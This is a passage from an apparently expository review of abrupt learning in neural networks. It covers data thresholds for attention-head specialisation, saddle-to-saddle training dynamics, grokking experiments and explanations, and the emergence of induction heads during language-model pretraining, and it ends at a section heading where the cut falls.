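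When the penalty on large weights is small, an intermediate phase appears. The two heads become different from each other, but only in directions unrelated to either feature, because they are fitting chance patterns in the training set. Their overlaps with the features remain identical, and the flipping feature goes unused. Someone who compared only the heads' attention patterns might conclude that they had specialised. Checking this would require testing whether the difference helps on new data. When this phase is the best solution, real specialisation also takes more data.

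In another version, every feature varies in sign and size from sequence to sequence, and some are stronger on average than others. Catteau and colleagues gave the layer two heads for each feature. At first, extra data makes the error on new sequences worse, because the heads have only noise to fit. Then a pair of heads aligns with the strongest feature, and with more data the next pair aligns with the next strongest. Each step is a separate second-order transition. The researchers calculated that the best possible method can begin to detect a feature of strength ν (its variance) once there are more than 1/ν² sequences per dimension, which is 0.04 for a strength of 5 and 0.0625 for a strength of 4. The attention layer needs more data than this to learn either feature, but it also learns the stronger one first.

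In this model, as the amount of data grows, the best solution captures simple patterns before subtle ones, whatever algorithm finds it. Researchers often observe networks learning in this order and attribute it to the training algorithm.

Simulations support these results better than they support the positional-semantic transition. Catteau and colleagues trained layers with D between 2,000 and 6,000 from random weights, ten times for each setting. They first removed any accidental overlap with the features, so the starting weights held no information about them. The trained layers matched the predicted best solutions.

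The theory uses the replica method and assumes replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of the method's copies of the network is equally similar. Mathematicians have proved that this gives the right answer when the loss has a single valley, and in some other cases, but not for this model. The assumption is most doubtful when the penalty on weights is small, where the heads differ without having learned anything useful. Only agreement with simulations supports it there.

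### Syntactic heads in a small language model

Catteau and colleagues also looked for a threshold in real text. They trained BERT-Small, a language model with four layers of eight attention heads that learns to fill in hidden words, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences from books and Wikipedia. Some heads in such models track grammatical relations. In "the dog barked", for instance, the grammatical parent of "dog" is "barked", and when processing one of these words, a syntactic head might put most of its attention on the other. To measure this, they counted how often the most-attended word was the correct parent in 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences. Each model's score is that of its best single head.

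The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the error on held-out text changed abruptly with it. In a separate comparison of three dataset sizes, models with too little data overfitted early without forming syntactic heads, while models with enough data formed them abruptly during training.

Catteau and colleagues write that these results "strongly suggest" a phase transition, which seems too strong because they tested only one size of model and so can't tell a rounded transition from a crossover. Repeated runs differed most near the sharp rise, as expected near a second-order transition, but a steep crossover could have the same effect, since small differences between runs matter most where a curve is steep. They also picked the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error from each run, which they acknowledge makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate.

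Scores for the four most common grammatical relations all rose at about the same dataset size, so the experiment did not show a cascade either. A cascade did appear in a synthetic task where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, each group less important than the one before. As dataset size increased, a small transformer used one group, then two, then all three.

### From amounts of data to training time

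These thresholds are all amounts of data, whereas progress through a single training run is measured in steps. The two are easiest to compare in online learning, where every batch consists of new examples, so the number of examples seen rises with each step.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed how the same kind of layer learns online. If the features have a non-zero average, all the heads first move towards it together, which takes a number of examples proportional to D. They specialise later, after a number proportional to D log D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant feature at about time 1 and to specialise at about time 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

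The delay arises because the heads start near a saddle point, where the loss is flat to begin with but falls away in some directions. Let m be the overlap with the strongest feature, and let C measure how sharply the loss curves downwards in that direction. While m is small, it grows exponentially:

m(t) = m(0) e^(Ct).

If the initial weights have typical size η, then m(0) is about η/√D, and m becomes large enough to affect the loss noticeably after a time of roughly ln(√D/η)/C. The loss barely changes for most of that time and then drops, even though m has been growing at a steady exponential rate from the start.

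Catteau and colleagues show that C also sets the critical amount of data. When the penalty on weights, λ, is large, the training objective for small m is

½(λ − αC)m² plus a constant,

where α is the number of examples per dimension. This has the same form as the ½rm² in Landau's polynomials. The heads stay unspecialised while the bracket is positive, and they specialise when α exceeds λ/C. So if one divides the critical amount of data by λ, and the specialisation time by ln(√D/η), both equal 1/C. A simulation with one feature, two heads and D = 5,000 agreed well with this.

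This gives part of stagewise training a statistical explanation. A capability that needs little data can also appear early in training, because the same curvature of the loss governs both. An instability that produces a kink as the amount of data increases also produces a sudden drop in loss during training. But Catteau and colleagues derived this correspondence only for the first specialisation, with a large penalty and very small initial weights. They expect the mechanism to hold in more realistic conditions, though with different numbers. The correspondence does not cover the phase in which heads differ by fitting noise, because a large penalty prevents that phase.

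The logarithmic delay is an effect of optimisation, and so is much of the variation between runs, because m(0) is random. At the settings of that last simulation, a run that started with a tenth of the typical overlap would specialise about 20 per cent later, although the critical amount of data would be the same. Sagitova and colleagues could match their simulations only by giving the theory each run's actual starting overlaps. Optimisation can also get stuck in a poor minimum, as Adam did in the positional-semantic model. Catteau and colleagues accept that other capabilities may appear suddenly for purely dynamical reasons, without any threshold in the amount of data.

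## Why learning over time moves in steps

Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, are the simplest networks that learn in sudden steps without any threshold in the amount of data. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training of these networks exactly and finds long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss.

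### One mode in a two-layer linear network

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix to get hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get its output. A single matrix could compute the same function, but a two-layer network learns it very differently than a one-layer network does.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, gives an example in which the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The correlations between items and properties split into independent patterns, or modes. One mode separates the animals, which can move, from the plants. A weaker mode separates the canary from the salmon. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger for broad distinctions because they account for more of the data.

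Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights are small and arranged so that the modes do not interfere. Each mode then comes down to two numbers: its weight a into the hidden layer and its weight b out of it. The mode appears in the output with strength u = ab, and it contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab),

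where the learning rate sets the unit of time. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny, learning is slow even though the error is at its largest. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small it grows exponentially, as e^(2st), and it levels off as it approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

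t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

From a starting strength of 0.001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its final value after ¼ ln 1999, or about 1.9 time units. A mode of strength 1 takes ½ ln 999, or about 3.5. The weaker mode's rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value lasts ½ ln 81, or about 2.2 units, and begins just as the stronger mode's rise is ending. Smaller starting weights delay both rises without making them faster. If both modes start at one millionth, a plateau of about 1.6 units separates the two rises, but the weaker mode's rise still lasts 2.2.

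In a network with a single layer, by contrast, every mode follows s(1 − e^(−t)), which has no plateau. Each mode rises fastest at the beginning and reaches half its final value at t = 0.69, whatever its strength.

In the two-layer network, the weaker mode can develop considerably before the loss drops. Its pattern in the hidden activations grows as the square root of u, so the internal representation is proportionally ahead of the output.

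| Time | Strength in the output (final value 1) | Size in the hidden layer (final value 1) | Share of the mode's loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 99.8% |
| 1.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 98% |
| 2.35 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 81% |
| 3.45 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 4.55 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1% |

By time 1.16 the mode has grown tenfold, but the loss it causes has fallen by less than 2 per cent. Anyone who knew which direction to measure could plot the logarithm of u and extrapolate the straight line to predict the jump. In this network, one can work out that direction from the data before training starts, but nobody can do this for a language model.

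Learning one mode at a time can also make an answer worse before it gets better. The network's prediction for whether a salmon can fly is the sum of the modes' contributions. Two strong modes, including the one for animals, push the prediction up early in training, and the weaker mode that separates birds from fish later pushes it down, even though the training data never change.

The formula closely matches simulated linear networks that start from small random weights. Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with S-shaped (tanh) units on a similar task and found roughly the same curves, though they warned that the match probably depends on the task.

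### From saddle to saddle

The point where a and b are both zero is a saddle. Once the network has learned the strongest mode, it is near another saddle, the best solution that uses only one mode. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that training from very small weights visits a sequence of such saddles, with the solution becoming more complex at each move. They proved this for the move from the first saddle to the second.

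*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the idea beyond linear networks to any layer made of interchangeable units, such as hidden units or attention heads. It proves that if a small network has a solution where the gradient is zero, a larger network can reproduce that solution, and the gradient is zero there too. The larger network can usually improve on the solution, so the point is a saddle. A network that passes close to such points behaves for a while like a smaller one, then starts using another unit.

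Either the data or the starting weights can space out the steps. In linear networks, the steps are spaced out because strong modes in the data grow faster than weak ones. In linear attention, where a head's output depends on the product of its query and key weights, the spacing comes from differences in the starting weights. Growth there is roughly of the form dv/dt = v², so a head that starts slightly ahead grows faster and its lead widens. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.08.

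These mechanisms lead to different predictions, and simulations matched them. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the heads' starting values then lie closer together, while adding hidden units to a linear network made little difference.

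Growth at a rate proportional to v² also gives less warning. The head that starts at 0.010 takes 50 units of time to double, about half the total wait, but only 9 units to grow tenfold from 0.1 to 1. An exponential curve fitted to the early growth would predict the jump far too late.

Depth has a similar effect. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a network with smooth nonlinear units stays near its first saddle when r of its layers start with weights of a small size ε. With r = 2, the time grows as ln(1/ε), as in the two-layer linear network. With r = 3 or more, it grows as (1/ε)^(r−2). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the time for two such layers, but multiplies it by about 10 for three and 100 for four. They also found that when the network has a single output, several features of the task can leave the saddle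 together, so a single drop in the loss can correspond to several new features.

Learning does not always move in steps. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus and eventually remove them. Zhang, Saxe and Latham also doubt that two-layer tanh networks generally move from saddle to saddle. Their account of the dynamics is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks.

### Plateaus from identical hidden units

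Symmetry between hidden units also produces plateaus. Rawal and DeWeese trace this finding to 1995 analyses of online learning in student-teacher networks by David Saad and Sara Solla and by Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze. The student networks' error plateaued before their hidden units specialised.

Two hidden units with exactly the same weights receive the same gradient, so they stay identical for the rest of training. Random starting weights prevent an exact tie, but early training can still move all the units towards the same average of the teacher's units, and they stay near it until the small differences between them have grown large.

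This plateau lasts until the differences between units have grown, and how long that takes can depend strongly on how the inputs are correlated. The specialised solution is better throughout, unlike in the unspecialised phase in Biehl and colleagues' calculation, which comes from a shortage of examples.

### Hidden progress on sparse parities

In all these cases the loss falls slightly during the plateau. On a sparse parity task, the loss shows even less sign of progress. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which k bits matter.

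If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of 3. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right one. Finding it is computationally difficult because a guess that includes two of the three correct bits does no better than chance, so nothing shows that a search is getting closer.

Barak and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a variety of networks learn sparse parities with ordinary training. On small instances, the error dropped abruptly after about n^O(k) steps, where the exponent grows at most in proportion to k. That is close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data.

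Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that training picks out the relevant bits gradually. Averaged over the data, the gradient differs slightly between the weights on relevant bits and the weights on irrelevant ones, and training amplifies this difference step by step. A measure of the difference rises while loss and accuracy stay flat. This rules out the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. The timing alone could not rule it out, because random search would take a similar number of steps. Researchers later built similar measures for networks that learn modular addition.

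This measure compares relevant bits with irrelevant ones, so it is easiest to compute for someone who already knows which bits are relevant.

### Abrupt learning in transformers

In recent theory, simplified transformers have saddles too. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains inputs and outputs of a randomly chosen linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict.

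If the query and key matrices of each linear-attention head are merged into one, the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network, and its loss drops once. If the matrices are separate, as they are in practice, the loss drops several times. With four-dimensional inputs, it dropped four times as the layer learned to use the directions of variation in the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest. The two versions can represent the same functions if they have enough heads, so the number of drops depends on how the weights are arranged and not only on the task. Layers with softmax showed the same contrast.

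A full transformer must also learn the vectors that represent its tokens. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer softmax transformer that learns these vectors and its attention together. In the artificial training text, each next token either repeats the current one or is drawn at random, and one token is more common than the rest. At first the attention weights receive almost no gradient, because they can affect the output only through token vectors and output weights that are still tiny. The token vectors line up along a single direction, which brings the network to a second saddle. There the attention weights grow exponentially, and attention focuses on the common token.

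Then the focus weakens again as the token vectors adjust, and a new direction becomes available for the next cycle. Experiments on two collections of real text, WikiText and TinyStories, showed similar cycles. This complicates tracking attention during training, because a head's focus on a token can rise and fall even when nothing has gone wrong.

Experiments provide the most direct evidence of what happens during a plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The model soon learned to copy the first number, but the overall loss barely moved between about steps 50 and 150. During those steps, the share of attention on the correct positions was already climbing. Over the whole run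 it rose from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than accuracy did.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention pattern directly. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they gave a new network the attention weights and token vectors from a trained one and trained only the rest, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the trained feed-forward layer instead did not help. These tests are good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the plateau, which a correlation between the two curves could not have shown.

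Gopalani and Hu also found a sign of the coming drop in loss that can be measured without knowing the right attention pattern. Early in the plateau, the hidden activations at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction), and the model tended to repeat the same token. Both effects began to fade before the loss dropped. The same effects appeared early in the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo, but that does not establish that they would precede any particular capability.

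### Telling a step from a true transition

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, separate the two kinds of change in a single model, a linear-attention head trained on a fixed set of examples. They solve exactly for how its weights change over time, which is where a step between saddles would appear. They also calculate a free energy, which predicts the model's errors after very long training and is where a thermodynamic transition would appear.

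When a network is too complex to solve mathematically, researchers need experiments to tell whether a step is a move between saddles or an equilibrium transition, which occurs at a threshold amount of data. The simplest experiment is to keep the data fixed and train for longer. A network near a saddle will eventually leave it. Below a true data threshold, however, the new solution is not the best one, so further training should not move a settled network to it. Researchers can also start with smaller weights, which delays a step between saddles but does not move an equilibrium transition.

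A first-order transition makes this test less reliable, because a network can stay stuck in the old solution, depending on where it started. One can then check whether the loss curves downwards in any direction around the current weights, as it does at an ordinary saddle but not at a local minimum. But Rawal and DeWeese point out that when several layers start with small weights, the first saddle can be so flat that this check finds no way down.

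The test physicists would trust most is whether the change sharpens as the system grows, as a true phase transition does. The rise of a mode from 10 to 90 per cent lasts ln 81/(2s), which does not depend on the network's width. But larger networks often start with a smaller overlap with the solution, as in Sagitova and colleagues' attention model, so the wait before the rise gets longer while the rise itself does not. On a plot scaled to the length of the run, the step then looks steeper and can be mistaken for a true transition. Measuring the rise in training steps avoids this mistake.

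Whether a network learns in steps can depend on a sharp transition in the scale of its starting weights. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of those weights to w^(−γ), where w is the width of a deep linear network, and let w go to infinity. Training starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle when γ is below 1, but close to a saddle when γ is above 1.

Most of these tests need many training runs. A single pretraining run on a stream of new text cannot separate the two explanations, because the number of steps and the amount of data increase together.

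## Grokking experiments in small networks

When a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, further training usually does little to help. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*, in which further training did help. They trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. Each number was given to the transformer as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the completed entries.

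In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the division table. It got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. The rise in test accuracy would take up most of the famous plot of this run if the time axis were linear. The axis is logarithmic, which makes the rise look more sudden, and later accounts often stress that suddenness.

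The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the transformer needed about 25 to 30 per cent of the table. In that range, removing 1 per cent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more closely together. The transformer never learned one operation, x³ + xy² + y, even with 95 per cent of the table as training data.

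### The circuit inside

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums as the training set and the whole training set at every step. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 steps.

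The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, which places a on a circle. The whole number k, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each increase of 1 moves the point. The middle layers then combine the sines and cosines of a and b with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

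and this gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

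The researchers used their knowledge of the circuit to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circuit starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss when those five are removed. On the training examples, it measures how well the network can do by memorising alone.

These measures divide training into three phases. During memorisation, the network fits the training examples without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises, because the network relies less on memorised answers and more on the circuit. Test accuracy is still low. During clean-up, weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumps. The jump probably comes this late because the memorised solution adds arbitrary amounts to the scores for unseen sums, and these can outweigh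 the circuit's contribution until they shrink.

In this run, the internal change was gradual and came before the much faster behavioural change. But nobody could have computed either measure during the run, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network.

### Rival explanations for the delay

The three phases leave open why training eventually favours the circuit, and why it takes so long.

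Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that two circuits compete under weight decay. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, whereas a circuit for the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical number of examples, the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising one, so weight decay favours it, but the network takes longer to learn it and memorises first. This account leads to two unusual predictions. A network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number ("ungrokking"). A network trained on close to the critical number should reach only middling test accuracy ("semi-grokking"). Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both.

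The role of weight decay is less settled than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, the general name for weight decay and similar constraints. Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. It did use small random batches, whose noise may have had a similar effect.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation, that grokking is a shift from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, the network's output is so sensitive to its weights that tiny changes are enough to fit the training data, and the hidden layers stay almost as they were at the start. The network then behaves like a linear model built on random features, and it generalises badly if those features suit the task poorly. Later, in rich training, the features themselves change and test accuracy rises. The delay before this rise should therefore depend on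 how strongly the output is scaled and how well the initial features match the task. It should also occur without weight decay.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already traced grokking to the size of the weights. Plotted against overall weight size, training loss typically looks like an L, because any sufficiently large weights can fit the data, while test loss looks like a U, because only a middle range generalises. A network that starts with oversized weights fits its training data quickly, and its weights then shrink slowly into that range. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks like those of Power and colleagues.

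In *Droplets of Good Representations* (2023), Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel treat grokking in a two-layer network as a first-order phase transition. In their theory, some hidden units take on a useful representation of the task while others remain as they were, much as droplets of liquid form in condensing vapour while the rest is still vapour. The theory predicts that the new representations differ sharply from the old ones. As with other first-order transitions, one would also expect a threshold, here in the amount of data, and some networks to stay stuck in the old solution even above it. Bi and colleagues' clock-face experiments could not settle whether the transition is first-order.

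In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found that grokking also occurs in linear regression, which has no hidden units and no features that could change. A shift from lazy to rich training therefore can't explain every case of grokking. They suggest that grokking is possible in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity, which is close to the idea of competing circuits.

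The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict happens inside a network during the delay. If circuits compete, the useful one should grow throughout. If the network is strictly lazy, its representation should hardly change until test accuracy starts to rise. If the transition is first-order, the useful representation should appear abruptly.

### Manifold capacity and the split between representation and readout

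*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the strictly lazy version with a measure based on manifold capacity, which extends Cover's count from single points to clouds of points. A network's activations for inputs that share a correct answer form a cloud, which researchers call a manifold. Suppose each manifold gets a label of +1 or −1 at random. Manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension at which a flat boundary can still separate the two groups. If every manifold is a single point, this is Cover's limit of 2. Wide or tangled manifolds are harder to separate, so they have a lower capacity.

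A real network has a fixed number of manifolds, so researchers vary the number of dimensions instead. They project the activations onto fewer and fewer random directions until a separating boundary exists only about half the time. The number of directions at that point is the critical dimension, and the capacity is the number of manifolds divided by it. For example, 100 manifolds with a critical dimension of 200 have a capacity of 0.5. If training reduces the critical dimension to 100, the capacity doubles to 1.

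Chou and colleagues divided each network into its final layer, the readout, and everything before it, which produces the representation. They trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks without attention) on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, and averaged the results over three runs. In every case the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy started to rise. The share of the total fall that came before that point was between 20 and 80 per cent when measured on training examples, and between 5 and 50 per cent on test examples.

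Meanwhile, the readout was learning mostly from patterns specific to the training examples. To show this, Chou and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between activations matched the correct labels. During the delay, the match was much better for training examples than for test examples, and the gap closed as the network grokked. They conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout, while the readout learns faster and overfits.

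This counts against a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, but the results for test examples are more mixed than the conclusion implies. At least half of the improvement came at or after the start of grokking, and in some networks almost all of it did. A weaker version of the account, in which features change slowly at first and faster later, would fit these results well.

### Effective dimension and circular structure

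Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, measured how many directions the activations occupy and then tried to control that number. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their independent directions, the effective dimension is

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

It equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

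Kazanskii trained MLPs with 128-unit hidden layers to add modulo 97 and, from step 2,000, penalized all variance outside a chosen number of leading directions. This cut the average time to grok from 362,000 steps to 6,900, a 52-fold speedup. In transformers, the best settings made grokking 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

The 52-fold figure overstates the method's advantage because the comparison networks used weak weight decay. With weight decay ten times as strong and no penalty on variance, the MLPs grokked after 27,000 steps on average, so the real advantage is closer to fourfold. Allowing 64 directions worked as well as allowing 16. In wider transformers, the penalty hindered grokking. With a width of 128, all five ordinary runs grokked, but only one of the five with the penalty did.

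These experiments show that changing the geometry can change when a network groks, but that does not make effective dimension a good way to predict when grokking will happen. Kazanskii describes a sharp collapse close to the jump in accuracy. However, in the ordinary MLPs that grokked, the effective dimension of the deepest layer had halved by step 19,000 on average, about 264,000 steps before the network met the criterion for grokking.

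*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) uses similar vocabulary for a different quantity. Its "effective dimensionality" describes how disturbances spread among the gradients, and it rises from 0.90 to 1.20 as a network learns. The paper's main task has only four inputs and no separate test set, so it does not show delayed generalisation.

If networks learn to add by rotation, a circular structure should appear. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for one without assuming any particular frequency. They used persistent homology, a method for finding holes in a cloud of points. It joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Points arranged in a ring form a loop at a small distance, and the loop fills in only when the distance is large enough to bridge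 the hole. The loop's persistence is the difference between these two distances.

Tang and colleagues applied this to the vectors that represent numbers in transformers and MLPs trained on clock faces with 113, 149 and 197 hours, running each setting five times. In the transformers trained on 197 hours, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 during memorisation, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as they grokked. When the researchers scrambled at least 20 per cent of the training labels, the transformers failed to generalise within 60,000 steps, and the link between loops and test accuracy largely disappeared.

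In transformers, the change in shape came about 1,000 steps after the change in accuracy, while in MLPs the two were roughly simultaneous. Tang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the lag in transformers is only two checkpoints. This lag need not contradict Nanda and colleagues' finding that the circuit forms first. Restricted loss filters out everything except the circuit, so it can detect a circuit that is still a small part of the representation. Persistent homology measures the whole point cloud, so leftovers from memorisation may hide the ring until clean-up has removed them.

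### The July 2026 audit

If the representation is still changing when test accuracy jumps, a measurement at that moment will not describe the finished network. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) set out to measure the size of this error. Truong trained MLPs to add and multiply modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six runs per setting, and held the overall size of the weights at a different fixed value in each setting. Truong then measured the effective rank of the vectors that represent the numbers. Like effective dimension, effective rank counts the directions in use.

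When test accuracy first reached 90 per cent, the effective rank was typically three to five times its eventual value. In the settings that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The median time from grokking until the rank settled was 17,000 to 18,000 steps, about as long as the wait for grokking. In a one-layer transformer, the rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its eventual value.

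Measuring networks at only one point in training can also miss differences between them. Truong compared two neighbouring settings whose effective ranks at the jump were 46 and 48. After long training, the first was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12.

The size of the lag depends on the architecture. In one transformer, 87 per cent of the compression was complete by the time it grokked. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, reduced this to 25 per cent. This comparison used few runs, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figures. A rank that has levelled off may also not be final, because some MLPs held a steady rank for a long time after grokking and then compressed again.

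Kazanskii found that collapse comes before grokking, while Truong found that compression comes after it. Kazanskii recorded when the effective dimension of the deepest layer's activations first fell by half. Truong recorded when the rank of the input vectors had completed 90 per cent of its remaining fall. Both findings could be right, because a long decline can reach the first threshold before grokking and the second after it.

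Truong's audit is a problem for anyone who compares networks by a single reading at the jump, or who treats "before" and "after" grokking as two settled states. It does not undermine the results of Tang and colleagues or Chou and colleagues, because they followed their measures throughout training. Truong does not claim that any published study drew a wrong conclusion from a snapshot.

### Why pretraining may be different

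Grokking requires a long period in which a network has memorized its training examples but has not learned the rule behind them. Small datasets repeated many times make this possible. In Power and colleagues' million-step run, the training set had 4,656 entries, and at their usual batch size of 512 the transformer would have processed each one about 110,000 times. A language model in pretraining processes most of its text only once or a few times. Nearly every batch therefore tests the model on new text, which leaves little room for a long gap between training and test performance. A skill that depends on a small set of heavily repeated documents could be an exception.

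Some demonstrations of grokking outside mathematics also depend on unusual training. Liu and colleagues' example with handwritten digits used 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and starting weights more than four times their normal size. When Chou and colleagues re-examined it, they found that the representation got worse during the delay and that final test accuracy was only about 80 per cent. The delay disappeared with standard training.

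Modular addition is also unusual in having one exact rule and a known geometry. Tang and colleagues found no sharp change in the loops when they repeated their analysis on handwritten digits. A language model learns many skills, most without a simple formula, so even if it learned some of them abruptly, a measure averaged over the whole representation might barely change.

The slow growth of a circuit while accuracy stays flat is more likely to carry over, because it does not require repeated data. Networks learning sparse parities make the same kind of hidden progress even when every batch is new.

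## Abrupt changes seen in language models during pretraining

Although pretraining offers little opportunity for grokking, some abilities still appear within a short stretch of training. The best-documented example is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. At least in small models, this ability depends mainly on induction heads.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has processed the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. C is a good guess, because C followed B last time. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to make this prediction.

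The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and adds information about that token to the activations. The activations at position 3 then encode that the token there is C and that the token before it was B. The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, where the current token is B, its query matches any position just after a B. Only position 3 fits, so the head puts most of its attention there and raises the score of C, the token at that position.

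The same procedure works for any tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. But it needs at least two layers, because an attention score depends only on the activations at the two positions involved, and without the previous-token head, the activations at position 3 contain no information about B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and makes the model more likely to output that token.

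### The window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic compared checkpoints from 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This score stayed below 0.15 until a model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and hardly changed afterwards. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a score of 0.4 means this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high with 500 tokens of context as with 50.

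Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads and barely developed in-context learning. The other models reached almost the same final score regardless of size. Larger models had a lower loss, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

The change also left a small bump in the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily. Even a small bump is notable because the loss averages over every kind of token. According to Olsson and colleagues, learning a skill such as arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the loss.

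Individual predictions changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" in places where the phrase had already appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The window is narrow only compared with a long training run. The small models, which had one to six layers, trained on about 10 billion tokens, so the window covers about a quarter of their training. Their checkpoints are about 50 million tokens apart, close enough to follow the rise in detail. In the large models, the window comes 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training, and the gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so at most one checkpoint falls inside it. The large models' checkpoints therefore show that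 the change happened early, but not how abrupt it was.

### Evidence that induction heads cause the change

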